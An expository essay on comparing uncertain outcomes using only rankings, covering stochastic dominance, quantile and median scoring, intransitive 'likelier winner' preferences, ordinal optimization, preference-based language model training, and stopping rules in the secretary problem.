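Random serial dictatorship, a well-known method, has people take turns in a random order, each keeping only their favourites among the options that remain. Here it yields a and b with probability 7/24 each, and c and d with probability 5/24 each. A fair coin flip between a and b is better. All four people still have a 1/2 chance of getting one of their favourites, but the third no longer risks c and the fourth no longer risks d, so we can reject the method's lottery without knowing anybody's utilities.

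Dominance alone can't score lotteries, because it leaves some pairs unordered. Any formula that gives each lottery a single number orders or ties every pair, so for those pairs it must rely on something besides the ranking. Dominance can still be used to test such formulas. A formula that gives a dominated lottery the higher score is wrong for every agent with that ranking. Adding the entropy to the average rank score fails this test, because it puts an 80% chance of X7 with a 20% chance of X4 above X7 for certain. The plain average passes in the eight-outcome example, where its only errors are in comparisons that dominance doesn't settle.

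### Two comparisons from the debate about optimization

Altair gave an example of such a comparison in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. A system starts in state C of five states ranked A < B < C < D < E. One action leads to B with probability 30% and D with probability 70%. Another leads to A with probability 40% and E with probability 60%. Altair thinks the only way to choose is to settle on some numerical measure of how much better E is than D, and so on for the other states.

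| | B or better | C or better | D or better | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% B, 70% D | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 40% A, 60% E | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Staying in C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither action dominates the other. If A, B, C and D have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first action has an expected utility of 2.4 and the second has 0.6 · u(E). The second is better if u(E) is greater than 4, and the first is better if it is less. With evenly spaced utilities, u(E) is exactly 4 and the agent is indifferent, so even a slightly larger gap between D and E would make the second action better.

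Altair's conclusion is a little too strong. By the formula from the proof, the first action is better when

0.4 · (step from A to B) + 0.1 · (step from B to C) + 0.1 · (step from C to D) > 0.6 · (step from D to E).

The weights on the left add up to 0.6, so the second action is better if the step from D to E is larger than each of the others, and the first is better if it is smaller than each of them. An agent that could only rank the steps by size might then have enough information to choose. But ranking the steps takes more information than ranking the states, so the ordering A < B < C < D < E is still not enough.

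Letting chance pick between the two actions, as one commenter suggested, doesn't settle which is better. The expected utility of an even mixture lies halfway between those of the two actions, so unless the agent is indifferent, mixing is worse than taking the better action. Mixing does limit the damage from choosing wrongly, which has some value for an agent that doesn't know its own utilities.

Altair didn't mention that, in the last row of the table, neither action is comparable with staying in C. For an agent with utilities 0 to 4, both actions are better than staying in C, with an expected utility of 2.4 against 2. If C is worth 2.9 instead, both are worse. So when the results are uncertain, the ordering doesn't determine whether an action moves the system up.

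The other example, from *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, involves two agents. One has even chances of the best and third best outcomes. The other has a 99% chance of the second best outcome and otherwise gets the fourth best. The post is right that a ranking cannot compare them, but this is because of the particular probabilities. Let q be the second agent's chance of the second best outcome.

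| | Best | Second best or better | Third best or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second agent | 0 | q | q |

If q is at most one half, the first agent dominates, because we can match the second agent's chance of the second-best outcome with an equal part of the first agent's chance of the best. In the remaining cases, the first agent gets at least the third-best outcome and the second agent gets the fourth-best. The second agent can never dominate, because it has no chance of the best outcome.

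At q = 0.99, which agent does better depends on the size of the steps between outcomes. The first agent does better when 0.5 times the step from second best to best, plus 0.01 times the step from fourth to third, exceeds 0.49 times the step from third to second. If the steps are of similar size, the two agents are nearly level. If the fourth best outcome is a catastrophe, even a 1% chance of it can make the second agent worse.

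The same difficulty arises in training language models, because developers usually train them on people's judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. These judgements are enough to compare two models if one is at least as good on every prompt, but not if each is better on some. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only such judgements can always find the model its developer would prefer. In the proof, each of two models is better on one of two prompts, and two possible developers agree about every response but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their judgements are identical, so any method picks the same model for both and is wrong for one. To measure how much each improvement matters, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay for it. In a test with models that differed on only three prompts,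 a method using these amounts chose the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for one using plain judgements. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues, however, that standard training already picks up the strength of preferences, because people choose the better response more consistently when the difference is large. But consistency is an imperfect measure of strength. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, people reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake almost as consistently as one with dangerous medical advice, though the medical advice is a much more serious fault.

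### How many comparisons stay open

Suppose there are n outcomes with no ties, and we draw two lotteries uniformly at random from the simplex, the set of all lotteries over those outcomes. For three outcomes, this means picking two random points in a triangle. The chance that one lottery dominates the other, so that the ranking alone settles the comparison, is exactly 2/n.

To check whether the first lottery dominates the second, we subtract the second's probability of each outcome from the first's. We then add up these n differences from the best outcome to the worst, keeping a running total. At each outcome, the total is the first lottery's probability of doing at least that well minus the second's, so the first lottery dominates if the total never falls below zero.

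Suppose the first lottery gives four outcomes, from best to worst, probabilities of 30%, 10%, 50% and 10%, and the second gives them 20%, 40%, 10% and 30%. The differences are +10, −30, +40 and −20, and the running totals are 10, −20, 20 and 0. The total goes both above and below zero, so neither lottery dominates.

The differences, arranged in a circle, are like the climbs and descents on a circular walk. They add up to zero, so the walk ends at the height where it began. Only a walker who starts at the lowest point never drops below the starting height. In the example, the lowest point comes just before the +40, and starting there gives running totals of 40, 20, 30 and 0. The other three starting points all lead to a negative total.

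So exactly one of the n starting points works (ties for the lowest point have probability zero). With random lotteries, the outcomes differ only in their position in the ranking, so the starting point that works is equally likely to be any of the n. The first lottery dominates if that starting point is the top of the list, which has probability 1/n. The second lottery has the same chance of dominating, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2/n.

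In *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable*, Fried (2019) obtained this result by integrating over the simplex. In *Relative volume of comparable pairs under semigroup majorization*, Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues (2024) derived it from a theorem about random walks. They show that it holds for any continuous distribution that treats the outcomes alike, not just the uniform one, whether the distribution favours lotteries that spread their probability widely or ones that are close to certain.

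With two outcomes, one lottery always dominates, because only the chance of the better outcome matters. With three, the chance that one of two random lotteries dominates the other is two in three. Fried's example of an undecided pair is an equal chance of all three outcomes against a coin flip between the best and the worst. The chance of dominance falls to 40% with five outcomes, 25% in the eight-outcome example, and 2% with a hundred outcomes. Describing the outcomes in more detail therefore makes the ranking settle a smaller share of comparisons between random lotteries, even though the ranking contains more information.

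Cunden and colleagues also measure how far a lottery L is from dominating another lottery M. In ranking terms, they replace M with a mixture that gives M with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise, then find the largest p at which L dominates the mixture. If L dominates M itself, p is 1. For uniformly drawn lotteries over many outcomes, this largest p is nearly evenly distributed between 0 and 1, so L is about as likely to fall far short of dominance as to come close.

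The number p can be calculated from the ranking and the probabilities alone, but it doesn't show which lottery is better. In Altair's example, the action that might lead to E dominates a lottery with a 60% chance of the other action and a 40% chance of A. In the reverse direction, p is zero, because the other action has no chance of E. Yet an agent that values E at 3.5, with A to D still at 0 to 3, prefers the other action.

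Agents don't choose between random points in a simplex. When one option is a more reliable version of another, dominance settles the choice far more often than 2/n of the time. But those are the easy choices. Once an agent has discarded every dominated option, the ranking can't settle any of the comparisons that remain.

### Optimization without lotteries

Altair accepts that a ranking can't order lotteries but denies that this is a problem for the study of optimization. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair describes optimization as only a system's state moving up an ordering. Only agents need utility functions, because they have to choose actions whose results are uncertain. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, changes a system's settings in whatever direction reduces its error, without comparing gambles. Natural selection doesn't involve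 comparing gambles either, since random mutations arise and some die out.

*Draft* gives a simpler case. Space probes land on a cloud-covered planet whose surface is full of craters, so most of them roll a long way and end up close together. Lower positions rank higher in the ordering. Nothing in the crater prefers low ground, so it would be odd to ask how much better the bottom is than a point halfway down, or what gamble would be equally good.

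*Order-theoretic optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, makes a good case for assuming only an ordering, because a theorem with fewer premises applies to more of the real world. Even time needs only an order, since all that matters is which of two moments came first. The page also notes that an ordering is enough to tell whether a system is moving up, but comparing how strongly two systems optimize typically takes something more, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

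Altair's position holds for a single, certain path, where the rank score provides the probability measure, but it does not extend to lotteries. *Draft* requires that any two states be comparable, because otherwise we wouldn't know whether to credit a process with getting above a given state. If we treat lotteries as the states and dominance as the ordering, three in four random pairs can't be compared even with only eight outcomes. Altair avoids the problem by working entirely in deterministic settings, where there is only one path and frequency doesn't matter.

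*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* finds difficulties even there, because a path goes through many states and we have to choose which of them count. Suppose one system passes through X2, X7, X3 and X4, and another through X4, X4, X5 and X5. The second ends in a higher state, but the first reaches the highest state, X7. If the process has a natural end, we can compare the final states. If it goes on forever, we need some way to combine the states along the path. We can't average them, because an ordering has no numbers to average. The post calls numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on an unjustified hack.

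The post considers several other ways to combine them:

- Taking the maximum, the minimum or the median needs only the ordering, but the choice between them matters a great deal. The maximum favours a system that peaks once, while the minimum favours one that never gets very bad.
- Requiring each state to be at least as good as the one before rules out a system that gets slightly worse and then much better.
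- Dividing the path into episodes leaves open where to divide it and how to combine the states within each episode.

This is the same problem as comparing lotteries, with shares of time in place of probabilities. If all that matters is how long a system spends in each state, one path is clearly better when it spends at least as much time as the other at or above every level. In the example, the first system spends a quarter of its time at X7, which the second never reaches, but the second, unlike the first, never falls below X4, so neither path is clearly better.

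Altair replies, in a passage the post quotes, that one should never combine states along a path, because the goodness of later states screens off the goodness of earlier ones. If an agent values the memory of something, that memory is part of the later state and affects that state's rank. This deals with the value of the past but not with the choice of an end point, since a process that never stops has no last state to judge it by. Ranking whole histories instead of momentary states would remove the problem of time, but the ordering would then have to include all the trade-offs between a short time in a very good state and a long time in a less good one, which a ranking of momentary states doesn't supply.

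Random transitions, the post's other difficulty, are harder to avoid, and Altair's own examples seem to involve them. Mutations are random, and in practice engineers run gradient descent on random samples of data. We can score the result of a single run by its place in the ordering. But to tell whether one training method optimizes better than another, we have to compare the distributions of their results, which are lotteries. That comparison depends on utilities even if no agent is choosing between the lotteries. Altair is not totally confident, though, that gradient descent and natural selection can't be described as calculating an expected utility.

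The post suggests looking for conditions under which an ordering of states produces at least an approximate ordering of paths. For lotteries, such conditions exist. Suppose an agent attempts seven independent tasks, succeeds at each with probability s, and reaches X0 if it completes none of them, X1 if it completes one, and so on. An agent with a higher s is more likely to complete at least one task, at least two, and so on up to all seven. Its lottery therefore dominates that of any agent with a lower s, and the ranking is enough to put all such agents in order. This works because the agents differ only in skill. If all seven tasks succeeded or failed together for one agent, its chances of X0 and X7 would both rise, and the ranking alone would no longer be enough to compare it with an equally skilled agent that attempted the tasks separately.

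## Scoring by the median outcome or by the chance of winning

Dominance leaves three in four random pairs of lotteries over eight outcomes undecided. Two other proposals decide many more pairs, also without using utilities. One scores a lottery by its median outcome, and the other prefers whichever lottery is more likely to turn out better.

### The median and other quantiles

To find a lottery's median, we go up the ranking from the worst outcome, adding up the probabilities, and stop at the outcome where the total reaches one half. If a lottery yields X6 with probability 51% and X0 otherwise, the total is 49% at X0 and stays there until X6, so the median is X6. Stopping at a different total gives a different quantile. The lower quartile, for example, is the outcome where the total reaches one quarter. The lowest and highest quantiles are the worst and best outcomes the lottery can produce.

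This procedure uses the order of the outcomes and their probabilities but never their labels. If we replace the labels 0 to 7 with their squares, or put ten trillion at the top, every outcome keeps its place and its probability, so we stop at the same outcome as before. The median of the new labels is therefore the new label of the old median:

median of f(L) = f(median of L), for every increasing relabelling f.

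Averages don't have this property, which is why taking square roots of the labels could reverse the order of X3 and a coin flip between X0 and X7. *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 1986) proved that every quantile has the property, and that no quantile gives a dominated lottery the higher score.

For the coin flip between X4 and X7, the total reaches exactly one half at X4, so the coin flip ties with getting X4 for certain. If we stopped only when the total exceeded one half, it would tie with getting X7 for certain. Neither rule ranks the coin flip between X5 and X6, as an agent with utilities 0 to 7 would, because both rules pick one of the lottery's own outcomes as its median.

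### The conditions that single out quantiles

Manski proposed quantiles without deriving them from axioms. Chambers (2009), in *An Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions*, derived them from three conditions on a rule that gives each lottery over numbers, such as sums of money, a number as its value.

1. Ordinal covariance: a continuous, strictly increasing relabelling of the outcomes relabels the value in the same way.
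2. Monotonicity: if one lottery dominates another, its value is at least as high.
3. Upper semicontinuity: if a series of lotteries gets closer and closer to some lottery, the value doesn't suddenly drop when it gets there.

Bellini and Peri (2021) explain in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* that only quantiles meet all three conditions for lotteries with outcomes in a bounded range. Upper semicontinuity resolves borderline cases upwards, so the median of a coin flip between X4 and X7 is X7. Lower semicontinuity, the opposite condition, resolves them downwards.

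Suppose a lottery pays either $10 or $20, and a relabelling keeps 10 and 20 fixed but moves every number in between, so that 15 becomes 16, for example. The relabelling doesn't change the lottery, so it can't change the lottery's value. It would change any value strictly between 10 and 20, so the value has to be 10 or 20. By monotonicity, the value can switch from 10 to 20 as the chance of $20 rises, but never back, so there is a threshold. The threshold is the same for every pair of outcomes, because some relabelling turns 10 and 20 into any other pair.

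Dominance determines the values of lotteries with more than two outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one half, and a lottery gives a 30% chance of X7, a 30% chance of X6, and a 40% chance of something worse. It dominates a lottery with a 60% chance of X6 and X0 otherwise. A lottery with a 30% chance of X7 and X6 otherwise dominates it. Both of these two-outcome lotteries have the value X6, so the original lottery also has the value X6, which is its median.

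Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, show that the first condition implies the other two if it also covers relabellings with flat stretches, which merge neighbouring outcomes into ties. If the rule must also give matching answers when we reverse the scale, the median is the only one that qualifies, at least for lotteries with no gaps in their range of outcomes. Switching from a firm's profits to its losses, for example, turns the 90th percentile into the 10th but leaves the median as the median.

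By these theorems, a score based on the ranking alone has to be a quantile if it must express each lottery's value as an equally good certain outcome and must not depend on how we label the outcomes. Bellini and Peri describe a looser family of rules in which the stopping point varies with the outcome. For example, a risk manager might use the 99% quantile for losses below some reference level and the 95% quantile for losses above it. But the reference level is extra information that the ranking doesn't contain.

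Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, states five axioms for an agent choosing between options whose outcomes depend on uncertain events. The probabilities of those events are not given.

1. Ordering: the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.
2. Pivotal monotonicity: every option has a pivotal outcome. Changing the other outcomes makes no difference as long as those above the pivotal one don't fall below it and those below don't rise above it. If the pivotal outcome changes too, with the others still on their own sides of it, the option gets better exactly when the pivotal outcome does.
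3. Comparative probability: suppose the agent would rather get the better of two outcomes in event E and the worse in event F than the other way round. Changing what happens in all other events never reverses this preference, although it can produce indifference.
4. Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent between all options.
5. Event continuity: we can divide the possibilities into finitely many events so small that a strict preference between two bets survives moving any one of them to the losing side of the preferred bet.

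With finitely many outcomes, an agent satisfies all five axioms if and only if it maximizes some fixed quantile. We can infer from its choices which quantile it maximizes and, unless it considers only the worst or only the best possible outcome, the probabilities it assigns to events. We can infer the order of its utilities but nothing else about them.

The choice of quantile determines an agent's attitude to risk. Manski shows that an agent that maximizes a higher quantile is more willing to gamble. Given a choice between X5 for certain and a gamble with a 51% chance of X6 and a 49% chance of X0, an agent that maximizes the median takes the gamble, and one that maximizes the lower quartile takes X5. The two agents can rank all eight outcomes identically, so scoring by quantile still requires one number besides the ranking, to specify the quantile.

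### Costs and uses of the median

With utilities 0 to 7, that gamble has an expected utility of 0.51 × 6 = 3.06, while a certain X5 has 5. Scoring by the median would still rank the gamble above X5 if X0 were a catastrophe, and it ranks the gamble equal to a certain X6. But if the chance of X6 falls from 51% to 49%, the median drops from X6 to X0, and the gamble ranks below a certain X1.

The sudden drop violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. X5 lies between X0 and X6, but every lottery over those two outcomes has a median of X0 or X6, so none is exactly as good as X5.

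The median also violates independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third one preserves their order. A 60% chance of X5, with X0 otherwise, has a median of X5, so it ranks above a guaranteed X4. Now suppose the agent gets its chosen option only with probability 60%, and X0 otherwise. The first option becomes a 36% chance of X5, with a median of X0. The second becomes a 60% chance of X4, with a median of X4, so the order reverses. The X4 option has the higher expected utility in both cases, 4 versus 3 and then 2.4 versus 1.8. An agent that went by the median would choose the X4 option in advance, then want to switch to the X5 option once it learned that its choice was going ahead.

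Bellini and Peri note that one small part of independence survives: if two lotteries have the same value at a given quantile, any mixture of them has that value there too. People also violate independence, but the median doesn't explain their choices in Allais's example. An agent who scores lotteries by a quantile would prefer the sure $2,400 to an option that pays at least as much on 99 tickets out of 100 only if that quantile were in the lowest 1%. In the second choice, both options pay $0 at such a low quantile, so the agent would be indifferent, whereas many people prefer the chance of $2,500.

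Manski calls the large number of ties a disagreeable feature and suggests breaking them with further quantiles. If we use the lower quartile to break ties, X6 for certain beats the 51% gamble, whose lower quartile is X0. The gamble still beats X5 for certain, because its median is higher.

Rostek defends quantiles by arguing that they need no utility scale and that extreme values have little effect on them. They therefore work for school grades from A to F or ratings on a website, which have an order but no agreed distances between them. Quantiles also exist for distributions whose tails are too heavy for an average to exist, which is a practical problem in insurance and finance.

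Rostek gives an example in which the median's resistance to extreme values helps even somebody who cares about total utility. A planner asks citizens how dense a new road network should be. If the planner will build the average of their answers, most people exaggerate. In a large population, nearly everyone who wants more than the average asks for the maximum, and nearly everyone who wants less asks for no roads at all. If the planner will build the median answer, nobody gains by exaggerating. In simulations, the median led to higher expected welfare at every population size. This is a good reason to use the median of people's answers, but success here is measured by total utility, which requires a cardinal scale.

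Because the median resists extreme values, scoring lotteries by it ignores the change Armstrong made when he raised X7 to ten trillion. Rostek advises against using quantiles when the spread of outcomes matters, and it usually does when one option is safe and the other could end in X0.

(Rank-dependent utility is a different theory, in which an outcome's rank within a lottery affects the weight on its probability while the outcomes keep their cardinal utilities.)

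### Choosing the likelier winner

The other proposal is to choose the lottery that is more likely to give the better outcome when one outcome is drawn independently from each. This improves on the median in one respect, because a lottery that dominates another always wins the comparison and never just ties. But like the median, it ranks a 51% chance of X6 above a certain X5, because the gamble turns out better 51% of the time. It has a worse problem when both options are uncertain.

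| Lottery | Outcomes | Median | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X4 for certain | X4 | 4 |
| B | 60% X6, 40% X0 | X6 | 3.6 |
| C | 30% X7, 70% X1 | X1 | 2.8 |

B beats A when B yields X6, which has probability 0.60. C beats B if C yields X7, or if C yields X1 and B yields X0, so its chance of winning is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58. A beats C when C yields X1, which has probability 0.70. The agent therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

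No score can reproduce these preferences, because B's score would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's. An agent could instead choose the option most likely to come out on top. Among all three, that is B, with probability 0.42, compared with 0.30 for C and 0.28 for A. Oddly, the agent would choose C over B if those were the only options, but switch to B if A were added.

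The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula published this paradox in 1959. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe how Steinhaus and Trybula applied it to steel bars. It can happen that a random bar of type A will probably be stronger than one of type B, one of type B stronger than one of type C, and one of type C stronger than one of type A. With three independent lotteries, the smallest of the three winning chances is at most (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. The example above reaches this limit if we change B's chance of X6 and C's chance of X1 to that value. The paradox can occur even when the lotteries have equal means and variances, as in a family of triplets due to Trybula that Yakusheva (2026) studies in *Nontransitivity in Trybula triplets*.

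The circle arises because the opponent changes between comparisons, and each opponent amounts to a different utility function. Against B, every outcome from X1 to X5 has the same 40% chance of being better, so the X1 that C usually yields is worth as much as X5, but against A, X1 is worth nothing.

Comparing every lottery with one fixed benchmark instead gives each a single score, its chance of beating that benchmark, so the ranking can't be circular. If the benchmark is X5 for certain, B scores 60%, C 30% and A 0%. Manski calls such a score "utility mass" and traces it back to the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér in 1930. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that this score is expected utility with a utility of 1 above the threshold and 0 elsewhere. If the benchmark is a random draw from the baseline, A has a 62.5% chance of doing at least as well, B 57.5% and C 47.5%. Expected utility with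 utilities 0 to 7 gives the same order. Choosing a benchmark thus means choosing utilities, as the result of Castagnoli and Li Calzi implies.

The economist and decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a theory in 1982 that covers both expected utility and the chance of winning. A number φ(x, y) represents how strongly the agent favours outcome x over outcome y, with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). The agent prefers L to M if

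Σ p(x) · q(y) · φ(x, y) > 0, summed over all pairs of outcomes,

where p and q are the probabilities in L and M. If φ(x, y) is the difference u(x) − u(y), the agent maximizes expected utility. If φ(x, y) is 1 whenever x is better than y, −1 whenever it is worse and 0 for ties, the agent picks the likelier winner. In that case, beating an outcome by one place counts for as much as beating it by seven.

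### Are circular preferences reasonable?

The statistician Colin Blyth defended preferences of this kind in 1972, and John Pratt objected to them the same year. Butler and Pogrebna side with Blyth. They imagine a fund manager who rewards a broker for picking the portfolio that does best over the next year. One portfolio earns $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, another earns $3 million for certain, and a third earns $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. The first probably beats the second, the second probably beats the third, and the third probably beats the first. A broker who assumed transitivity would choose the first over the third and have the smaller chance of the reward.

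The example is correct, but it doesn't show that preferences over outcomes can reasonably be circular. The reward changes the outcomes to winning and losing, which are all that matter to the broker, whatever the portfolio earns. A different rival makes a different contest. Within each contest, a broker who picks the portfolio more likely to win is maximizing expected utility.

Butler and Pogrebna also tested whether people have circular preferences. They asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to choose between pairs of lotteries from 11 sets of three. In ten of the sets, between 4% and 35% of the students made circular choices, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random. In the other set, about 60% did, both times they were asked. That set contained £10 for certain, a 2/3 chance of £15 with £3 otherwise, and a 1/3 chance of £27 with £5 otherwise. The most common circle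 in it ran in the opposite direction to the one that the chance of winning predicts. For example, students with this pattern chose the certain £10 over the £15 lottery, which pays more two times out of three. The result is evidence that some people have circular preferences, but these students weren't choosing the lottery that was more likely to pay more.

A stronger argument for the rule comes from social choice theory, which studies how groups can combine their members' preferences. Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets a few modest conditions unless one person dictates the result. Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), apply similar conditions to lotteries. The group must respect unanimous preferences, treat its members alike, and base its preferences among any set of alternatives only on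 the members' preferences among that set. They don't require preferences to be transitive, but they keep continuity and a condition called convexity, which ensures that some lottery is always unbeaten. If members may rank the alternatives in any order, a method can meet these conditions only when every member compares lotteries by which is more likely to give the better alternative, and in that case exactly one method meets them.

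This is a substantial result for a committee that knows only its members' rankings. But it concerns which preferences a group can combine, and gives no reason to think that an individual member would prefer B to A.

It does offer a way out of the cycle for an agent that can randomize. Suppose the agent takes A with probability 4/19, B with 10/19 and C with 5/19. This mixture has an even chance against each of the three, so neither they nor any mixture of them can beat it. With utilities 0 to 7, its expected utility is about 3.47, less than the 4 the agent would get by taking A.

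## A worked decision: when to stop interviewing candidates

In the secretary problem, a puzzle about choosing under uncertainty, an interviewer sees n candidates for a job one at a time, in random order, and has to hire or reject each on the spot. Rejected candidates don't come back, and an interviewer who reaches the last candidate has to hire them. The puzzle became widely known in 1960, when Martin Gardner published a version in *Scientific American* that used numbers on slips of paper, as Samuels (1993) recounts in *Secretary Problems as a Source of Benchmark Bounds*.

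The outcomes are the n candidates, ranked from worst to best. The interviewer can choose only a stopping rule, not a particular candidate. Because the candidates arrive in random order, every stopping rule produces a lottery over them. Two interviewers who rank the candidates the same way can therefore disagree about when to stop.

The simplest rules have a cutoff, c. The interviewer rejects the first c − 1 candidates, whatever they are like, and then hires the next one who is better than everybody before. With 100 candidates, cutoffs of 10 and 37 produce these lotteries:

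| | Cutoff 10 | Cutoff 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hiring the best candidate | 22% | 37% |
| Chance of hiring one of the ten best | 78% | 67% |
| Chance of having to take the last candidate | 9% | 36% |
| Median rank of the person hired (1 is best) | 4th | 2nd |
| Average rank of the person hired | 9.6 | 19.5 |

Neither lottery dominates the other, since a cutoff of 37 gives the better chance of hiring the best candidate and a cutoff of 10 gives the better chance of hiring someone in the top ten. The ranking alone therefore can't settle which is better. The median favours the cutoff of 37, whose median hire is the second best candidate, compared with the fourth best for the cutoff of 10. The average rank favours the cutoff of 10. The drawback of waiting longer is that the strongest candidate may be among the 36 already rejected. Nobody later can then beat them, so the job goes to whoever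 is last.

### The 37% rule

Suppose the interviewer wants the highest possible chance of hiring the very best candidate, who is equally likely to arrive at any position. If the best candidate arrives at position k, at or after the cutoff, the interviewer hires them unless an earlier candidate already has the job. The job is still open if the best of the first k − 1 candidates was one of the c − 1 the interviewer skipped, which has probability (c − 1)/(k − 1). So

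P(best) = (1/n) · Σ (c − 1)/(k − 1), summed over k = c to n.

When n is large and the interviewer skips a share x of the candidates, the chance of success is close to −x ln x. The derivative, −ln x − 1, is zero at x = 1/e, or about 37%, where the chance of success is also 1/e. *Heuristic Solutions for the Best Secretary Problem* (2025) attributes the exact version of the rule to a 1966 paper by Gilbert and Mosteller. With 100 candidates, cutoffs of 37 and 38 give nearly the same chance of success, 37.1%.

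This goal amounts to a utility of 1 for the best candidate and 0 for everyone else, so the second best is worth no more than the worst. In *Low-dimensional optimal stopping with rank-dependent loss*, Gnedin and Carreira (2026) write a family of such goals as a loss q(r) for hiring the r-th best candidate. The loss is a utility function with its sign reversed, and the interviewer tries to keep it low on average. For the 37% rule, q is 0 for the best candidate and 1 for all the others. Setting q(r) = r instead makes every step down the ranking equally bad.

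### Minimizing the expected rank

Chow, Moriguti, Robbins and Samuels (1964), in *Optimal selection based on relative rank*, solved the problem for q(r) = r. Their interviewer learns how each candidate ranks among all those seen so far, not only whether the candidate is the best yet. A candidate who ranks j-th among the first i of n candidates has an expected final rank of j(n + 1)/(i + 1). For example, the second best of the first 60 out of 100 has an expected final rank of about 3.3. The interviewer should hire a candidate whose expected final rank is no higher than the expected rank from carrying on. We can calculate the latter by working backwards from the last candidate, whose expected rank is (n + 1)/2.

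The resulting rule lowers its standards as time runs out. For large n, as Krieger and Samuel-Cahn (2009) describe in *The Secretary Problem of Minimizing the Expected Rank*, the interviewer rejects the first 25.8% of candidates and accepts only the best so far until 44.8% have gone by. The second best so far is also acceptable until 56.4%, then the third best, and so on. The expected rank is 3.60 with 100 candidates, and as n grows it approaches

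(1 + 2/1)^(1/2) · (1 + 2/2)^(1/3) · (1 + 2/3)^(1/4) · … ≈ 3.87.

So even with a million candidates, the interviewer can expect to hire somebody who ranks about fourth. The 37% rule would give an expected rank of about 184,000, because more than a third of the time it ends with an essentially random candidate.

The requirement to hire someone accounts for a good part of the 3.87 expected rank. Krieger and Samuel-Cahn found simple rules that leave the job empty 5% of the time and, when they fill it, hire someone with an expected rank of about 2.99. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad an empty job is compared with a poor hire, and a ranking of the candidates doesn't include that.

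### Maximizing the expected value

In *A new secretary problem with rank-based selection and cardinal payoffs*, Bearden (2006) thought it unnatural that the classical problem gives no credit for hiring anyone but the best candidate. Someone who tries to sell an asset at its highest price still gains from selling it slightly below the peak. Bearden gave each candidate a value, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and made the payoff the value of the person hired. The interviewer never sees the values and learns only whether each candidate is the best so far.

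The best of t uniform values averages t/(t + 1). With a cutoff of c, the interviewer reaches candidate t with probability (c − 1)/(t − 1), and candidate t is the best so far with probability 1/t. Multiplying the three gives candidate t's contribution to the expected payoff, (c − 1)/[(t − 1)(t + 1)]. An interviewer who reaches the last candidate has to take them whatever their value, so that candidate contributes (c − 1)/(n − 1) times the average value of 1/2.

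To add up the contributions, we can write 1/[(t − 1)(t + 1)] as half of 1/(t − 1) − 1/(t + 1). Almost everything then cancels, leaving

V(c) = (2cn − c² + c − n)/(2cn) = 1 − 1/(2c) − (c − 1)/(2n).

The term 1/(2c) is the cost of stopping too early, when being the best so far means little. The term (c − 1)/(2n) is the cost of waiting too long. The derivative of V is 1/(2c²) − 1/(2n), which is zero when c = √n. The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. (Bearden's paper calls the curve convex, but it is concave.)

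With 100 candidates, the best cutoff is 10, which gives an expected value of 1 − 0.05 − 0.045 = 0.905. A cutoff of 37 gives 0.81. The difference grows with the number of candidates, because the expected value approaches 1 with the square-root cutoff but never gets much above 0.82 with the 37% rule, where the loss from waiting stays at about 0.18. The 37% rule is correct for someone who values only the best candidate, but it gives a lower expected value to someone who cares about the quality of whichever candidate they hire.

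Bearden's goal looks different from that of Chow and colleagues, but it leads to the same preferences. Among n uniform values, the r-th highest averages 1 − r/(n + 1), so if the interviewer judges candidates only by comparing them,

expected value = 1 − (expected rank)/(n + 1).

The two rules differ because the interviewers have different information. *Secretary Problem with quality-based payoff* (Blanc, Borthagaray and colleagues, 2016) confirms that someone who minimizes expected rank but sees only whether each candidate is the best so far should also use a cutoff near √n. An interviewer who can recognize the second and third best so far can hire one of them late in the process instead of taking a chance on the last candidate. With 100 candidates, this extra information raises the expected value from 0.905 to 0.964.

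### How the cutoff depends on the distribution

The square root comes from the assumption that values are uniform. Blanc and colleagues kept the rest of Bearden's problem and changed the distribution.

| Candidates' values | Best cutoff with 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 |
| Exponential | 1,022 |
| Pareto, with a 1/x² chance of a value above x | about 2,500 |
| One candidate worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 3,680 |

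The interviewer sees the same things in every row, and the candidates' ranking stays the same. Only the gaps in value between them differ. The more of the total value lies with a few exceptional candidates, the longer it is worth waiting for one. If almost every candidate is equally excellent, the best cutoff is 2, however many candidates there are. Samuel-Cahn (2005), in *When Should You Stop and what do You Get?*, likewise found that both the stopping time and the reward depend strongly on the distribution.

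An interviewer who averages the rank scores has to use the cutoff from the exponential row, whatever the candidates are really worth. With 100 candidates, that cutoff is 20. The rank score is the negative logarithm of the chance that the baseline does at least as well as a given candidate. If the baseline is to hire at random, that chance is uniformly distributed, so the scores are exponentially distributed.

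Blanc and colleagues also prove that no distribution justifies a cutoff much above n/e. The expected value of the best of k candidates rises as k increases, but in steps that never get larger. Waiting is most worthwhile when the steps don't shrink at all, which happens when a single candidate has all the value. The 37% rule therefore has the longest waiting period that any utility function can justify for a rule of this kind.

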